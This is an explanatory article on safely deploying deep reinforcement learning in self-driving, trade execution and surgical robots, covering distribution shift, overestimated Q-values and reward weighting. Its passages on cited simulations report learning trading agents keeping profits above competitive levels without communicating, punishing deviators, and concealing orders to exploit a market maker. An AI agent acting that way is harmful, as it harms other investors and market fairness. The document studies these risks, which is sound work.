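# Deploying deep reinforcement learning safely in driving, trading and medical robotics when the environment is not fully known

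## What these agents are and what they do not know

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, called an agent, to choose actions by trial and error. Each action or series of actions earns a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The method became famous through games such as Go, where the rules never change and both players see the whole board. Engineers now use it, or hope to use it, to drive cars, execute trades and guide surgical robots, where conditions change and the agent sees only part of them. Most of the learning takes place in a simulator, because a half-trained agent makes mistakes that nobody would accept on a street or in an operating room. The safety problem begins when the agent moves from the simulator to the real world, which differs from it in ways the designers only partly know.

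### The parts of the problem

In a self-driving car merging onto a freeway, the *agent* is the software that decides how to drive. Everything that responds to its decisions, including the other drivers and the road surface, is the *environment*. At each step, perhaps ten times a second, the environment is in some *state*, which includes where the vehicles are, how fast they are moving, how much ramp is left and how well the tires grip. The agent picks an *action*, such as a little more throttle, and the state changes. The designers score each step with a number, the *reward*, adding a little for progress, subtracting some for harsh braking and subtracting far more for a collision. Training produces the *policy*, the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less.

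Because training aims to maximize the return, the agent can learn to accept less reward now for more later. Braking on the ramp lowers the reward for a second or two, but it may open a gap that makes the rest of the merge safe. Delayed effects also make learning hard, because a collision at second eight may result from a decision at second three, and the algorithm has to work out which of about fifty decisions caused it.

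The standard mathematical form of this setup is the Markov decision process. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing $a$ in $s$. Write $r_k$ for the reward at step $k$ and $G$ for the discounted return. The value of the policy, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the return to expect from following it from state $s$ onward:

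$$G=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots,\qquad V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G\mid s_0=s\,]$$

The expectation averages over chance in the environment and any randomness in the policy's choices. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the agent plans. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of its full value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it counts for almost nothing, and the agent effectively plans one second ahead, which is too short for merging into traffic.

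The related Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ gives the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. Many algorithms learn Q and then choose the action with the highest value. Chi and colleagues note that in a Markov decision process, at least one policy is best from every starting state. This holds only if the agent observes the full state, and only for the $P$ in the model. In all three sectors, the agent observes less than the full state and the model's $P$ is an approximation.

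### Why a neural network, and what it costs

If there were only a few states, the agent could use a table listing the best action for each. But a merge described by 20 quantities, each divided into ten levels, has $10^{20}$ states, and no fleet or simulator could visit them all. A neural network replaces the table with a function with adjustable parameters. Similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, so experience from one merge carries over to similar ones.

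RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, has described Aiden, a trading agent that buys or sells a large block of shares for a client within a fixed time. Aiden's input is several hundred numbers. Some describe the market, such as recent price changes or an imbalance between buy and sell orders, and others describe Aiden's own recent behavior and the shares still to trade. The network outputs a probability for each of several levels of aggressiveness, from doing nothing to trading at once at the price on offer. The system draws one level at random according to those probabilities and turns it into an order. The reward depends on the gap between the price Aiden achieved and the market's volume-weighted average price over the period, which nobody knows until the period ends.

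During training, a second output of the network, the critic, predicts the total reward from the current situation onward. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that turn out better than predicted more likely and those that turn out worse less likely. Another rule limits how much a single update can change the policy, because large changes make learning unstable.

A network is less predictable than a table. An engineer can read a table row by row, but nobody can read several million parameters that way. A table also has visible blanks, whereas a network returns an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. The probabilities always add up to one, so a confident-looking output is no evidence that training covered the situation. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo does not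 trust a single network that goes from pixels to steering, partly because it is hard to understand how such a system reaches its decisions. A separate layer therefore checks every path Waymo's driving model proposes. JP Morgan phased out a deep neural network that it had launched in 2019 for executing currency trades, as the trade publication Risk.net reported in *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*. The bank cited complexity and problems with interpreting data, and turned to simpler models that it could explain more easily to clients.

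### What the agent cannot see

The car's sensors measure the position and speed of the vehicle in the next lane, but not whether its driver means to let the car in, and they reveal little about road friction until the tires start to slip. This is called *partial observability*, which means that the agent's observations leave out facts that affect what will happen. A trading agent may not see that a large investor has split an order into small pieces to hide it, or that the market has entered a new regime, a lasting change in how participants trade. A surgical robot's camera shows the surface of the tissue but not a blood vessel that may lie just underneath, and the tissue's stiffness becomes clear only when the instrument pulls on it.

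Two states that look identical can therefore call for opposite actions. The textbook remedy is to keep a *belief state*, a probability for every state the environment might be in, given all observations $o$ and actions so far:

$$b_t(s)=\Pr(s_t=s \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\;a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

After each action the agent updates the belief in two steps. It first uses $P$ to predict where each possible state would lead, and then gives more weight to the states that best explain the new observation:

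$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; \Pr(o_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)$$

Suppose the merging agent starts with an 80% belief that the other driver will yield, but after half a second the other car has not slowed. If 30% of drivers who intend to yield have not slowed by then, compared with 90% of those who do not intend to yield, the belief drops to 57%. A good policy would then keep room to brake, and it might also edge toward the lane line to learn from the other driver's reaction.

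Computing the exact belief requires the true transition rule and sensor behavior, which nobody knows for a freeway, so engineers usually let the network build its own summary of the past. Aiden does this with a recurrent layer, which passes a set of numbers from each time step to the next. Training rewards summaries that lead to good trades in the simulated market, and these may differ greatly from a correct belief.

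A trading agent can lose money when its inputs leave out something important about the market. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (Lillo, 2026) describes an agent trained to act as a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference in price. The agent learned in a market with steady order flow, where it beat a standard mathematical quoting rule at every level of risk. When the flow leaned persistently to one side, the agent still did better than the rule, but it built up inventory and lost heavily. Two extra inputs made it profitable again: a running statistical estimate of which way the flow was leaning, and a measure of how unevenly the agent's own quotes exposed it to incoming orders. The first is a small belief state, computed outside the network. The order book was artificial and its orders arrived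 at random, so the size of the effect in a real market remains unknown.

### Randomness and ignorance

Even an agent that observed everything would face two kinds of uncertainty. The simplest way to learn a transition rule, which Chi and colleagues set out formally, is to try an action in a given state many times and count what follows. Suppose the tires lose grip in 10% of hard stops on a certain wet surface. After 100 trials, the estimate of that figure has a standard error of three percentage points. After 10,000 trials, the error is 0.3 points. This shrinking error reflects *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. The 10% chance of losing grip is randomness that more trials cannot reduce. The sensible response to that randomness is to keep a longer following distance, while the response to lack of knowledge is to collect data or stay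 off that surface until someone has.

The formula for the return accounts only for randomness. It averages over the outcomes that $P$ allows, and during training $P$ belongs to the simulator. If the simulator models ice incorrectly, the agent will learn a policy that works very well on simulated ice but not necessarily on real ice. A million more simulated stops will nearly eliminate the agent's error about the simulator without reducing its error about the road. The agent can therefore act wrongly with confidence, and the amount of simulated experience alone is weak evidence of safety.

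The border between the two kinds depends partly on what the agent observes. In Lillo's experiment, a run of one-sided orders was random given the original agent's inputs, but became partly predictable once the agent had the extra estimate. The driver in the next lane is a mixed case, because no amount of past data will settle what this particular driver intends, but watching for half a second helps.

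### Learning from reward and learning from examples

Reinforcement learning is easy to confuse with *imitation learning*, in which engineers record experts at work and train a network to output what the expert did in each situation. Imitation learning needs neither a reward function nor a simulator. But experts rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. A small error takes the network into a situation the expert never faced, where its next error is likely to be larger. An agent that learns from reward practices on its own mistakes and can become better than any teacher, but its designers have to supply a reward function and an environment to practice in, and either can be wrong.

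In finance, the models most similar to these agents are those that predict prices. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, contrasts a model that forecasts a share price one second ahead and leaves the trading to other software with a reinforcement learning model that also chooses the level at which to place an order. It chooses the level that contributed most to profitable runs in the past.

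Many systems combine training methods. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo trains its driver on examples from real driving, including improved alternatives to maneuvers that went poorly, and with rewards and penalties in simulation. The Chinese supplier Momenta (2026) describes the same sequence for its R7 driving model as a move from "Imitation" to "Imagination".

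The most celebrated surgical system, *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses no reinforcement learning in its published method. It controls a robot with two policies that learn by imitation. The upper policy gives instructions in ordinary language, including corrections when something has gone wrong, and the lower one turns them into movements. The system carried out steps of a gallbladder removal without human help on eight organs outside the body, and succeeded on all eight. This is a strong result for imitation learning, but it does not show that reinforcement learning is ready for surgery.

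### How far each sector has got by late 2026

Driving is the furthest along of the three fields. Momenta's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes R7, its driving software, in three layers. The company first trains a model on recorded driving to predict how traffic will develop, then turns that model into a simulator that responds to the car's actions, and finally runs reinforcement learning in the simulator over millions of situations. Momenta declared R7 in mass production in April, but the later filing dates its arrival in mass-produced cars to the third quarter. The first production model was a plug-in hybrid Cadillac that SAIC-GM announced on August 12, according to Gasgoo's *All-New Cadillac XT5 PHEV becomes first production model to feature Momenta R7* (2026). In that car, R7 is a driver assistance system, so a human still has to supervise.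 More than a million vehicles carry Momenta's software, but that count includes every generation, and the number running R7 is not given. GMT8 Press repeats a consultancy's claim that Momenta already had models based on reinforcement learning in mass production in 2025, so R7 may not have been the first of its kind.

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo confirms in its accounts that it uses reinforcement learning but does not specify how much of the cars' skill comes from it, and Momenta's April announcement gives no such information for R7. An outsider therefore cannot use these descriptions to credit either company's safety record to reinforcement learning or to blame the method for a particular crash.

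In trading, most disclosures come from banks that sell trade execution to clients. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017) reported that J.P. Morgan had tested LOXM in Europe and planned a global rollout. The system learned from billions of historic and simulated trades. RBC launched Aiden in October 2020 (Markets Media, *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform*, 2020). Two years later it added a second algorithm, which uses more than 300 inputs and aims to trade close to the price at the moment the order arrives. In Crowdfund Insider's *RBC Capital Markets Introduces Aiden Arrival, the Second Algorithm on Aiden Platform* (2022), the bank says the algorithm gains experience in real time, whereas RBC Borealis describes training in a simulated market. It is unclear from these descriptions whether the policy keeps changing while it handles client orders,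 which is important for anyone who has to test it. These agents also have a narrow job, since they only decide how to execute trades that someone else has chosen.

Firms that trade with their own money have revealed less. When AFM questioned a sample of high-frequency firms in 2022, it found no reinforcement learning in their trading algorithms, though some firms said it might come into use there in the near future. At four major Dutch traders, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for liquid, standardized instruments relied on other kinds of machine learning, mainly to predict prices, according to AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*. That survey is now four years old, but AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) lists harm from self-learning trading algorithms among its risks and calls for clear accountability standards before AI trading agents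 operate at scale, which suggests the regulator did not think they were doing so yet.

The surgical work is still preclinical. Even SRT-H, which succeeded in all eight of its trials, worked on organs that neither bleed nor move with a patient's breathing. Eight trials are also too few to rule out a high failure rate, because a system that failed on three patients in ten would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

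## Finding where a trained policy can go wrong

A *distribution shift* is any difference between what an agent encountered in training and what it encounters in use. The term is so broad that a buyer learns almost nothing from the claim "robust to distribution shift" unless someone also states what shifted and by how much.

### Five things that can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by their source. They write the probability of a single step, with state $s$, observation $o$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and reward $r$, as a product of five factors:

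$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\;p(o\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,o)\;p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

A shift means that at least one of these factors has changed:

- *Starting states*, $p(s)$ at the beginning of an episode. An agent that learned to drive on highways starts its first trip in a town full of roundabouts.
- *Observations*, $p(o\mid s)$. A technician remounts a surgical robot's camera at a slightly different angle, so the same tissue produces a different image.
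- *The policy's implementation*, $p(a\mid s,o)$. Engineers round the network's numbers so that it runs on a cheaper chip, and some of its choices flip. Ordinary learning also changes this factor, but Wibowo and colleagues do not count that as a shift.
- *Dynamics*, $p(s'\mid s,a)$. A sell order that used to lower a share price by one cent lowers it by three, because other traders have withdrawn.
- *Reward*, $p(r\mid s,a,s')$. An exchange raises its fees, and trades that used to pay now lose money. A policy that has stopped learning goes on making them.

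A good test before release can catch changes between training and use, but others happen while the agent is in service, after it has passed every test.

Two changes can also hide each other. In an example from the taxonomy, an agent starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is now mirrored. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time, but those observations are all wrong. Many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs check only the statistics of the inputs, so they cannot detect the problem until the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

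### Robustness to one change says little about the next

Wibowo and colleagues reanalyzed published results from CARLA, a driving simulator. Seven methods learned to drive on highways from camera images and were then tested in new conditions without further training. SVEA scored slightly higher in mildly altered weather than in training, but lost 96% of its score on new road layouts with roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. Five of the other six methods lost more than 80% on those layouts. The exception, DrQ, lost 58%, but its training score was less than half that of most of the other methods. The percentages are approximate because the training scores were read from published graphs, but the gap between the weather and road-layout results is far too large for that to matter. The taxonomy classes both weather and road layout as starting states, so robustness did not carry over even within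 one category.

The evidence closest to surgery comes from simulated robot arms. When the experimenters replaced the arm with a different model that accepted the same commands, every method lost between 75% and 84% of its score. In a test with a simulated robotic hand, a method called PIE-G lost 17% of its score after a small change of camera position and 81% after a large one. Neither test involved soft tissue, but hospitals do change instruments and cameras, and these losses are a reason to retest a policy after each such change.

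Wibowo and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which an agent crosses a grid to a target while avoiding ten obstacles. Three standard algorithms trained for 250 episodes, then for another 150 after one of the five factors changed. When the obstacles began to move, DQN, which learns Q-values, recovered to a success rate of 91%, while PPO, which limits how far one update can change the policy, ended at 40%. When the agent's view was shifted by one cell instead, PPO ended at 90% and DQN at 61%. Rounding the network's outputs hardly affected DQN at first, but its success rate later fell from 96% to 77%. Each figure averages only five runs, which varied a lot, so the exact rankings are uncertain. No algorithm came first under every change, which agrees with the larger benchmarks.

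The experiment's success rate is an average over the last 50 episodes, so the first failure after a shift lowers it by at most two percentage points. A dashboard that averages in the same way would still show a high success rate for some time after the policy starts failing.

### How a small mismatch becomes harm

Many networks compute functions made of straight-line pieces, and beyond their training data they continue the last piece. Suppose a network has learned from simulated stops at up to 25 meters per second (56 mph) how far ahead a car must start braking. If the car slows by 5 meters per second every second, the correct distance is $v^2/10$, which is 62.5 meters at 25 meters per second and 122.5 meters at 35 (78 mph). Continuing in a straight line from the last training speed, the network gives 112.5 meters at 35 meters per second, which is ten meters too short but looks as precise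 as its correct answers.

Algorithms that learn Q-values have a further weakness. After each step they move the value of the action just taken toward the reward plus the best value available in the next state:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much weight the new experience gets. The update uses the maximum of the estimated action values, which tends to be too high when the estimates are noisy. Suppose the next state has five actions, each with a true value of 10, but the agent has tried them only a few times, so its estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the five estimates will be about 12.3 on average. The update carries this excess into the value of the previous state, and later updates pass it further back. With enough data to cut the standard deviation to 0.2,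 the excess shrinks to about 0.2. Values are therefore most inflated where the agent has the least data, and a policy that picks the highest value will tend to go there.

In a simulator, the agent partly corrects this error because it tries the overrated action and gets a worse result than predicted. An agent that learns only from fixed records, such as past trades or recordings of operations, cannot make this correction. Wibowo and colleagues note that its policy may choose actions that the records barely cover, even though the environment has not changed. They class this as a problem of data coverage rather than a shift. The result is much the same for whoever deploys the agent, because it first tries the action in service.

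Errors then breed further errors, as they do in imitation learning. A car that brakes ten meters late ends up closer to the truck ahead than it ever was in training. Even without this feedback, small error rates add up quickly. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of error at each decision and makes ten decisions a second, the chance of at least one error in a minute is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{600}\approx 0.45$$

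The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance that the next decision will be wrong. Real errors cluster. The scene and the fog barely change in a tenth of a second, so a policy that was wrong once will probably be wrong again. Suppose the average rate stays at 0.1% but errors always come in runs of twenty. Only about 3% of minutes then contain an error, compared with 45% before, but each run is two seconds of continuous wrong driving, or 50 meters at freeway speed. The next decision can often correct a single error but can do little about a run of twenty. The average error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of danger, and an evaluator should also measure how long errors last.

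### When the environment responds to the agent

In the formula for a single step, other drivers and traders are part of the dynamics. Unlike ice or tissue, they can adapt to the agent's behavior, so the dynamics can change after a successful launch even if the software does not. If drivers discover that a robotaxi always yields, more of them will cut in, and the car will face more forced merges than it did in training. Traders who notice an agent selling at regular intervals can sell just ahead of it, and some may learn to manipulate prices at its expense. In an operating room, an assistant who has come to trust the robot may stop correcting its small mistakes.

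The problem becomes harder when the others are learning agents too, because then each agent's training data depend on what the others are learning. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such a market. In each period a new asset trades once, and a few informed traders know what it is worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, another group of investors responds only to the price, and a market maker sets that price largely from the total flow of orders. If the asset is worth more than people think, the informed traders earn most as a group by all buying modestly, which keeps the price low. Each of them alone would gain by buying more. In the competitive outcome they all buy heavily and most of the profit disappears. Dou and colleagues place the learned outcome on a scale between these two:

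$$\Delta=\frac{\pi_{\text{learned}}-\pi_{\text{competitive}}}{\pi_{\text{cartel}}-\pi_{\text{competitive}}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the average profit, so $\Delta$ is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. The baseline had two informed traders that learned Q-values. They could not communicate, and each saw only the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. The experimenters ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended each session only when the strategies had stayed the same for a million periods. Average profits were above the competitive level at every noise level, and were highest when noise was very low or very high.

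The two extremes have different causes. When noise is low and many investors respond only to price, a large price move shows that someone traded aggressively in the previous period. The agents learn value estimates that favor modest trading after a moderate price move and aggressive trading after a large one. Aggressive trading in one period therefore leads to low profits in the next, although none of the agents reasons about punishment.

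With heavy noise, the price reveals too little for this to work. The profit from a large order then depends heavily on what the noise traders happen to do. If an early large order loses badly, the algorithm gives that action a low value and stops choosing it, so the estimate is never corrected. If the order wins by luck, the algorithm repeats it and the inflated value comes down. The errors that remain are therefore underestimates of the value of large orders, the reverse of the inflated values described above. As a result, all the agents trade less aggressively, which raises their combined profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Both mechanisms left the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. Adding more informed traders weakened the effect.

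These agents stored their values in tables, but Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, found a similar result with deep networks, in a task close to that of RBC's Aiden. Two agents each have to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten periods, and every sale lowers the price for both. The competitive benchmark is a race in which each sells early to get ahead of the other. Both would do better by selling ten units per period. In all ten trained pairs, both agents had lower costs than in the race, though higher than with even selling.

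To find out what sustained this arrangement, Koulouris and Campajola trained a new agent to exploit the usual selling pattern, and then forced one of the original agents to copy the new agent's opening trade. The other original agent, which could observe the change only through the price, responded by selling faster in periods two to five. This pushed the price down while the forced agent still held much of its stock. In every pair, the forced agent lost more from this response than it had gained from the copied trade. However, the simulated price had almost no random movement, and there were only two sellers. The result may not hold in a busy real market, since the punishing strategy in Dou and colleagues' market broke down when noise was high. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, report that learning bidders also kept profits above the competitive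 level in some of their simulated power markets.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so agents with no agreement and no intent cannot collude. This is a fair point about the word, and it matters in law. Dou and colleagues say that antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and that these outcomes largely escape enforcement. They also concede that the timid-trading version may not count as collusion under the stricter usage of earlier research. But other investors bear the cost whether or not it is called collusion. The firm that owns the agent also has reason to care, because part of the agent's profit depends on competitors behaving as they did in training, and one new competitor could take that profit away.

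Similar agents can also *herd*, acting the same way at the same time. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues note that all their traders used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier, and that real firms often build on similar underlying models. They do not study herding, but the same similarity would encourage it. In Koulouris and Campajola's market, selling 100 units permanently lowers a price of 10 by 1%. If twenty agents with near-identical policies read the same signal and each sold 100 units at once, the same formula would give a fall of 20%. An agent that had trained alone would never have met such a fall and might respond by selling more. Every car in a fleet likewise runs the same policy and shares its faults, which is why a robotaxi recall can cover a whole fleet.

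### When a useful signal stops helping

Markets also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, tested a trading agent across such a change. A large language model converted each day's news and company filings into a few numbers per stock, such as how positive the news was and whether the sources conflicted. A PPO agent learned to trade 21 stocks from these numbers and prices, using data from 2023 and 2024. In that period, two of the four news measures had a weak but real correlation with returns over the next five days.

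Yang compares the agents by their Sharpe ratio, which divides average excess return by its variability, so higher is better. During the tariff shock in the first half of 2025, the agent with news signals scored −0.411, while an otherwise identical agent that received only prices scored 0.010. In the calmer second half, the agent with news scored 1.001 and the price-only agent scored 0.809. A third agent received economy-wide measures instead, such as expected market volatility and the interest rates that risky companies pay. It roughly matched the price-only agent during the shock and had the highest score of any agent in the second half, at 1.099. Holding an index fund beat every agent in that half, at 1.756.

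Yang's explanation is that news about single companies matters little when one large risk moves all of them. In the taxonomy's terms, the dynamics changed. Each day's sentiment score could look normal even though it no longer predicted the next week's returns. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each result averages five training runs, and the differences between agents were not statistically significant. The news signal had also turned slightly negative in Yang's check on data from February 2025, so it may have been unreliable for reasons other than the shock. A firm can still learn from the study that testing whether a signal predicts returns is different from testing whether the policy trades well with it, and that both tests need data from more than one regime.

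### Comparison with a well-tuned rule

Every planned deployment has a simpler competitor, a fixed rule that someone has tuned with care. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, ran this comparison for a task in computing. A controller decides every 15 seconds how many copies of an online service to run. Too many copies waste money, and too few make the service slow. The rule aims to keep the processors 70% busy:

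$$\text{copies needed}=\left\lceil \text{current copies}\times\frac{\text{processor use in percent}}{70}\right\rceil$$

When four copies are running at 90%, the rule gives a target of six copies. Six learning algorithms were trained on traffic that drifted randomly, then run on five other traffic patterns without retraining.

The rule was the cheapest workable controller on all six patterns, and it never broke the service limits when traffic was steady, periodic or slowly rising. Shift explains only some of the learned policies' failures, and the rule also broke the limits when traffic changed suddenly. Two of the learning algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, failed badly even on the traffic they had trained on. Their violation counts exceed the number of decisions in a run, so the unit is unclear, but they were clearly far worse than the rest. Of the other learning algorithms, PPO handled the three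 easy patterns as well as the rule did. On traffic with sudden bursts it averaged 13.7 violations against the rule's 30.0, at 24% higher cost. SAC averaged only 1.9 violations on its training traffic but 18.9 when traffic suddenly tripled. That was slightly worse than the rule's average of 15.0, although SAC's count varied widely between training runs.

In driving, trading and surgery too, a fixed rule has no training data to depart from, so an engineer can work out in advance how it will respond to a new condition. Engineers can also use the same method of comparison, which is to tune the rule properly, train each learned policy several times, and test all of them on conditions that are new to the learned policies. The rule's success in this task probably won't carry over, because processor use measures what matters here directly and almost immediately, and no sensor measures a driver's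 intentions or the strength of a blood vessel in that way. Mistakes in this task are also much less harmful, since they slow a few web pages, while a mistake in surgery can tear an artery.

Rules can fail too. In Lillo's experiment, one-sided order flow hurt the mathematical rule even more than it hurt the learned agent. An opponent that learns can also exploit a rule that never changes. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Simulated Financial Markets*, trained an agent with private information to trade against a market maker that followed a fixed quoting rule. Over 3,000 episodes the agent became profitable, partly by learning to conceal its orders when the price was far from its private estimate.

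### Listing the unknowns of a planned deployment

The taxonomy includes a protocol for experiments, in which researchers state when the change occurs, which factor changes and by how much, then measure the effect against an unchanged reference and claim no more than the test covered. Before deploying an agent, a team can use it, with a few additions, to list what the team does not know.

1. Write down the agent's job, its *operating domain* (the conditions under which it may act) and whether it will keep learning in service.
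2. For each of the five factors, write what the simulator or the records assumed and what could differ in reality. People who do the job every day usually know more of these differences than the engineers.
3. Add the people and machines that may respond to the agent, and the situations that its training data barely cover.
4. Give each entry a plausible range. Note whether the agent's observations would reveal the problem, how quickly harm would follow and whether anyone could undo it.
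5. Turn the worst entries into tests, with an unshifted run and a well-tuned rule for comparison. If nobody can test an entry, narrow the operating domain to exclude it.

The table shows what steps 2 and 3 might produce for three agents. One merges onto freeways, one sells large blocks of shares for clients, and one holds tissue aside during surgery.

| Source of the unknown | Freeway merging | Selling a block of shares | Holding tissue aside |
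|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | A ramp shorter than any in the simulator | An order ten times the usual size | Scars from an earlier operation |
| Observations | Road salt on a camera | Prices that arrive late | Blood on the lens |
| Implementation | A compressed network for older cars | New servers that round numbers differently | A smaller network on the robot's own computer |
| Dynamics | Wet leaves that halve the grip | Buyers who vanish after bad news | Inflamed tissue that tears easily |
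| Reward | A new local ban on late merging | A client who now values speed over price | A patient on blood thinners, for whom small bleeds matter more |
| Responses of others | Drivers who close the gap when they recognize the car | Traders who sell ahead of the agent | An assistant who relaxes their own grip |
| Thin data | Merges in front of long trucks | Days of market panic | Bleeding that has already started |

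Step 4 then separates entries that look similar when listed. Grip is among the worst entries for the merging agent. At 25 meters per second, a car needs about 40 meters to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and about 80 meters if wet leaves halve the coefficient. The cameras give little warning, and a crash could follow within seconds. The team can vary friction in the simulator and on a test track. Until it has done so, it can keep the agent off wet roads in autumn.

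The vanishing buyers are a milder case because the agent's inputs show the price falling, the loss builds up over minutes or hours, and a human can stop the selling halfway. Even so, if the agent's average price is two percentage points worse than the simulator predicted, a $50 million order costs the client an extra $1 million. Market panics are rare in the records, so this entry also needs artificial scenarios, including some in which other agents sell at the same time.

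Tissue is the hardest of the three cases. The force on it is roughly its stiffness multiplied by how far the robot stretches it, so if a patient's tissue is twice as stiff as the simulated tissue, a five-millimeter pull produces twice the force, but the camera image shows the same five millimeters. A tear takes a fraction of a second and nobody can undo it, so the agent also can't learn the limit by trial and error on patients. A force sensor on the instrument would at least let the agent observe the force.

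## Setting the goal and the limits

An agent that holds tissue aside during surgery must pull hard enough to expose the organ without pulling too hard. Its designers can combine both requirements in one reward, or reward a clear view of the organ and limit force separately. Most projects begin with a single reward because the standard algorithms are designed to maximize one.

### Weights are safety decisions

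A driving reward usually adds several terms, each multiplied by a weight $w$:

$$r = w_1\cdot\text{progress}\;-\;w_2\cdot\text{harsh braking}\;-\;w_3\cdot\text{collision}$$

The weights in a reward function determine how much of one goal the agent will give up for another. Suppose saving ten seconds earns 1 point and a collision loses 1,000. An agent that maximizes expected reward will take any shortcut that saves ten seconds, as long as it adds less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. If it finds one shortcut a day with a risk close to that, it will crash about once every three years. The team accepted that risk when it chose the weights, though nobody on it would have approved the risk if it had been stated directly.

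A much larger penalty can distort training. If the penalty for a collision is a million points, one simulated crash outweighs everything else in a batch of training data, and the agent may learn never to leave the ramp. A larger penalty also does nothing to reduce dangers that the reward function omits.

### A driving reward with gaps in it

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) lists every term and weight of its reward, so an outsider can trace failures back to the reward. The researchers, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, hope to run their policy on a real car in Tartu. They trained it by self-play, in which one network drives all the moving cars in the simulator. The map covers 436 km of the city's lanes. Each episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and places 32 vehicles in a square 200 meters wide, along with stationary cars and pedestrians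 who follow fixed paths.

A car receives a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches on its route, and the waypoints lie about five seconds apart at the speed limit. The penalty for hitting another vehicle at $v$ meters per second is $C(1+0.1v)$, where the weight $C$ lies between 0 and 1. The penalty for hitting the edge of the road uses the same formula with its own weight. Crossing the stop line at a red light brings a penalty of up to 1, and each tenth of a second of acceleration or braking above 3 m/s² brings a penalty of up to 0.01. Smaller terms reward the car for staying near the center of its lane, pointing along the road and continuing to move.

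Each simulated driver has randomly drawn reward weights, which the network receives as inputs. The simulation therefore includes both careful and reckless drivers. For example, a driver with a comfort weight of 0.01 and a collision weight of 0.1 is traveling at 15 meters per second (34 mph) when the car ahead stops. Braking to a halt at 4 m/s² takes 3.75 seconds and brings a penalty of about 0.38. Hitting the car brings a smaller penalty of 0.25. With a collision weight of 1, the crash penalty is 2.5, and the driver also loses all later rewards because the crash ends the drive.

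The penalty weights changed how the drivers behaved. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved at least one driver with a collision weight below 0.1. Pairs with such a driver make up only 19% of all pairs, so they were about four times as likely to collide as other pairs. The weight for leaving the road made a difference only when it was low. Drivers with a weight of 0.3 hit the road edge about as often as drivers with a weight of 1.

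Sisask and colleagues trained two small networks of about 600,000 parameters each. One, Deep Sets, condenses the surroundings into a short summary and has a memory. The other, a Transformer, relates every nearby object to every other but takes only the present moment as input. Each trained for eight to ten days on a single Nvidia B200 chip, which gave Deep Sets 630 years of simulated driving and the slower Transformer 57 years. The team tested both with all penalties set to their maximum. The table compares their driving scores with those of GIGAFLOW, an earlier and larger self-play system, on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator. The score, out of 100, combines route completion with deductions for infractions.

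| Routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

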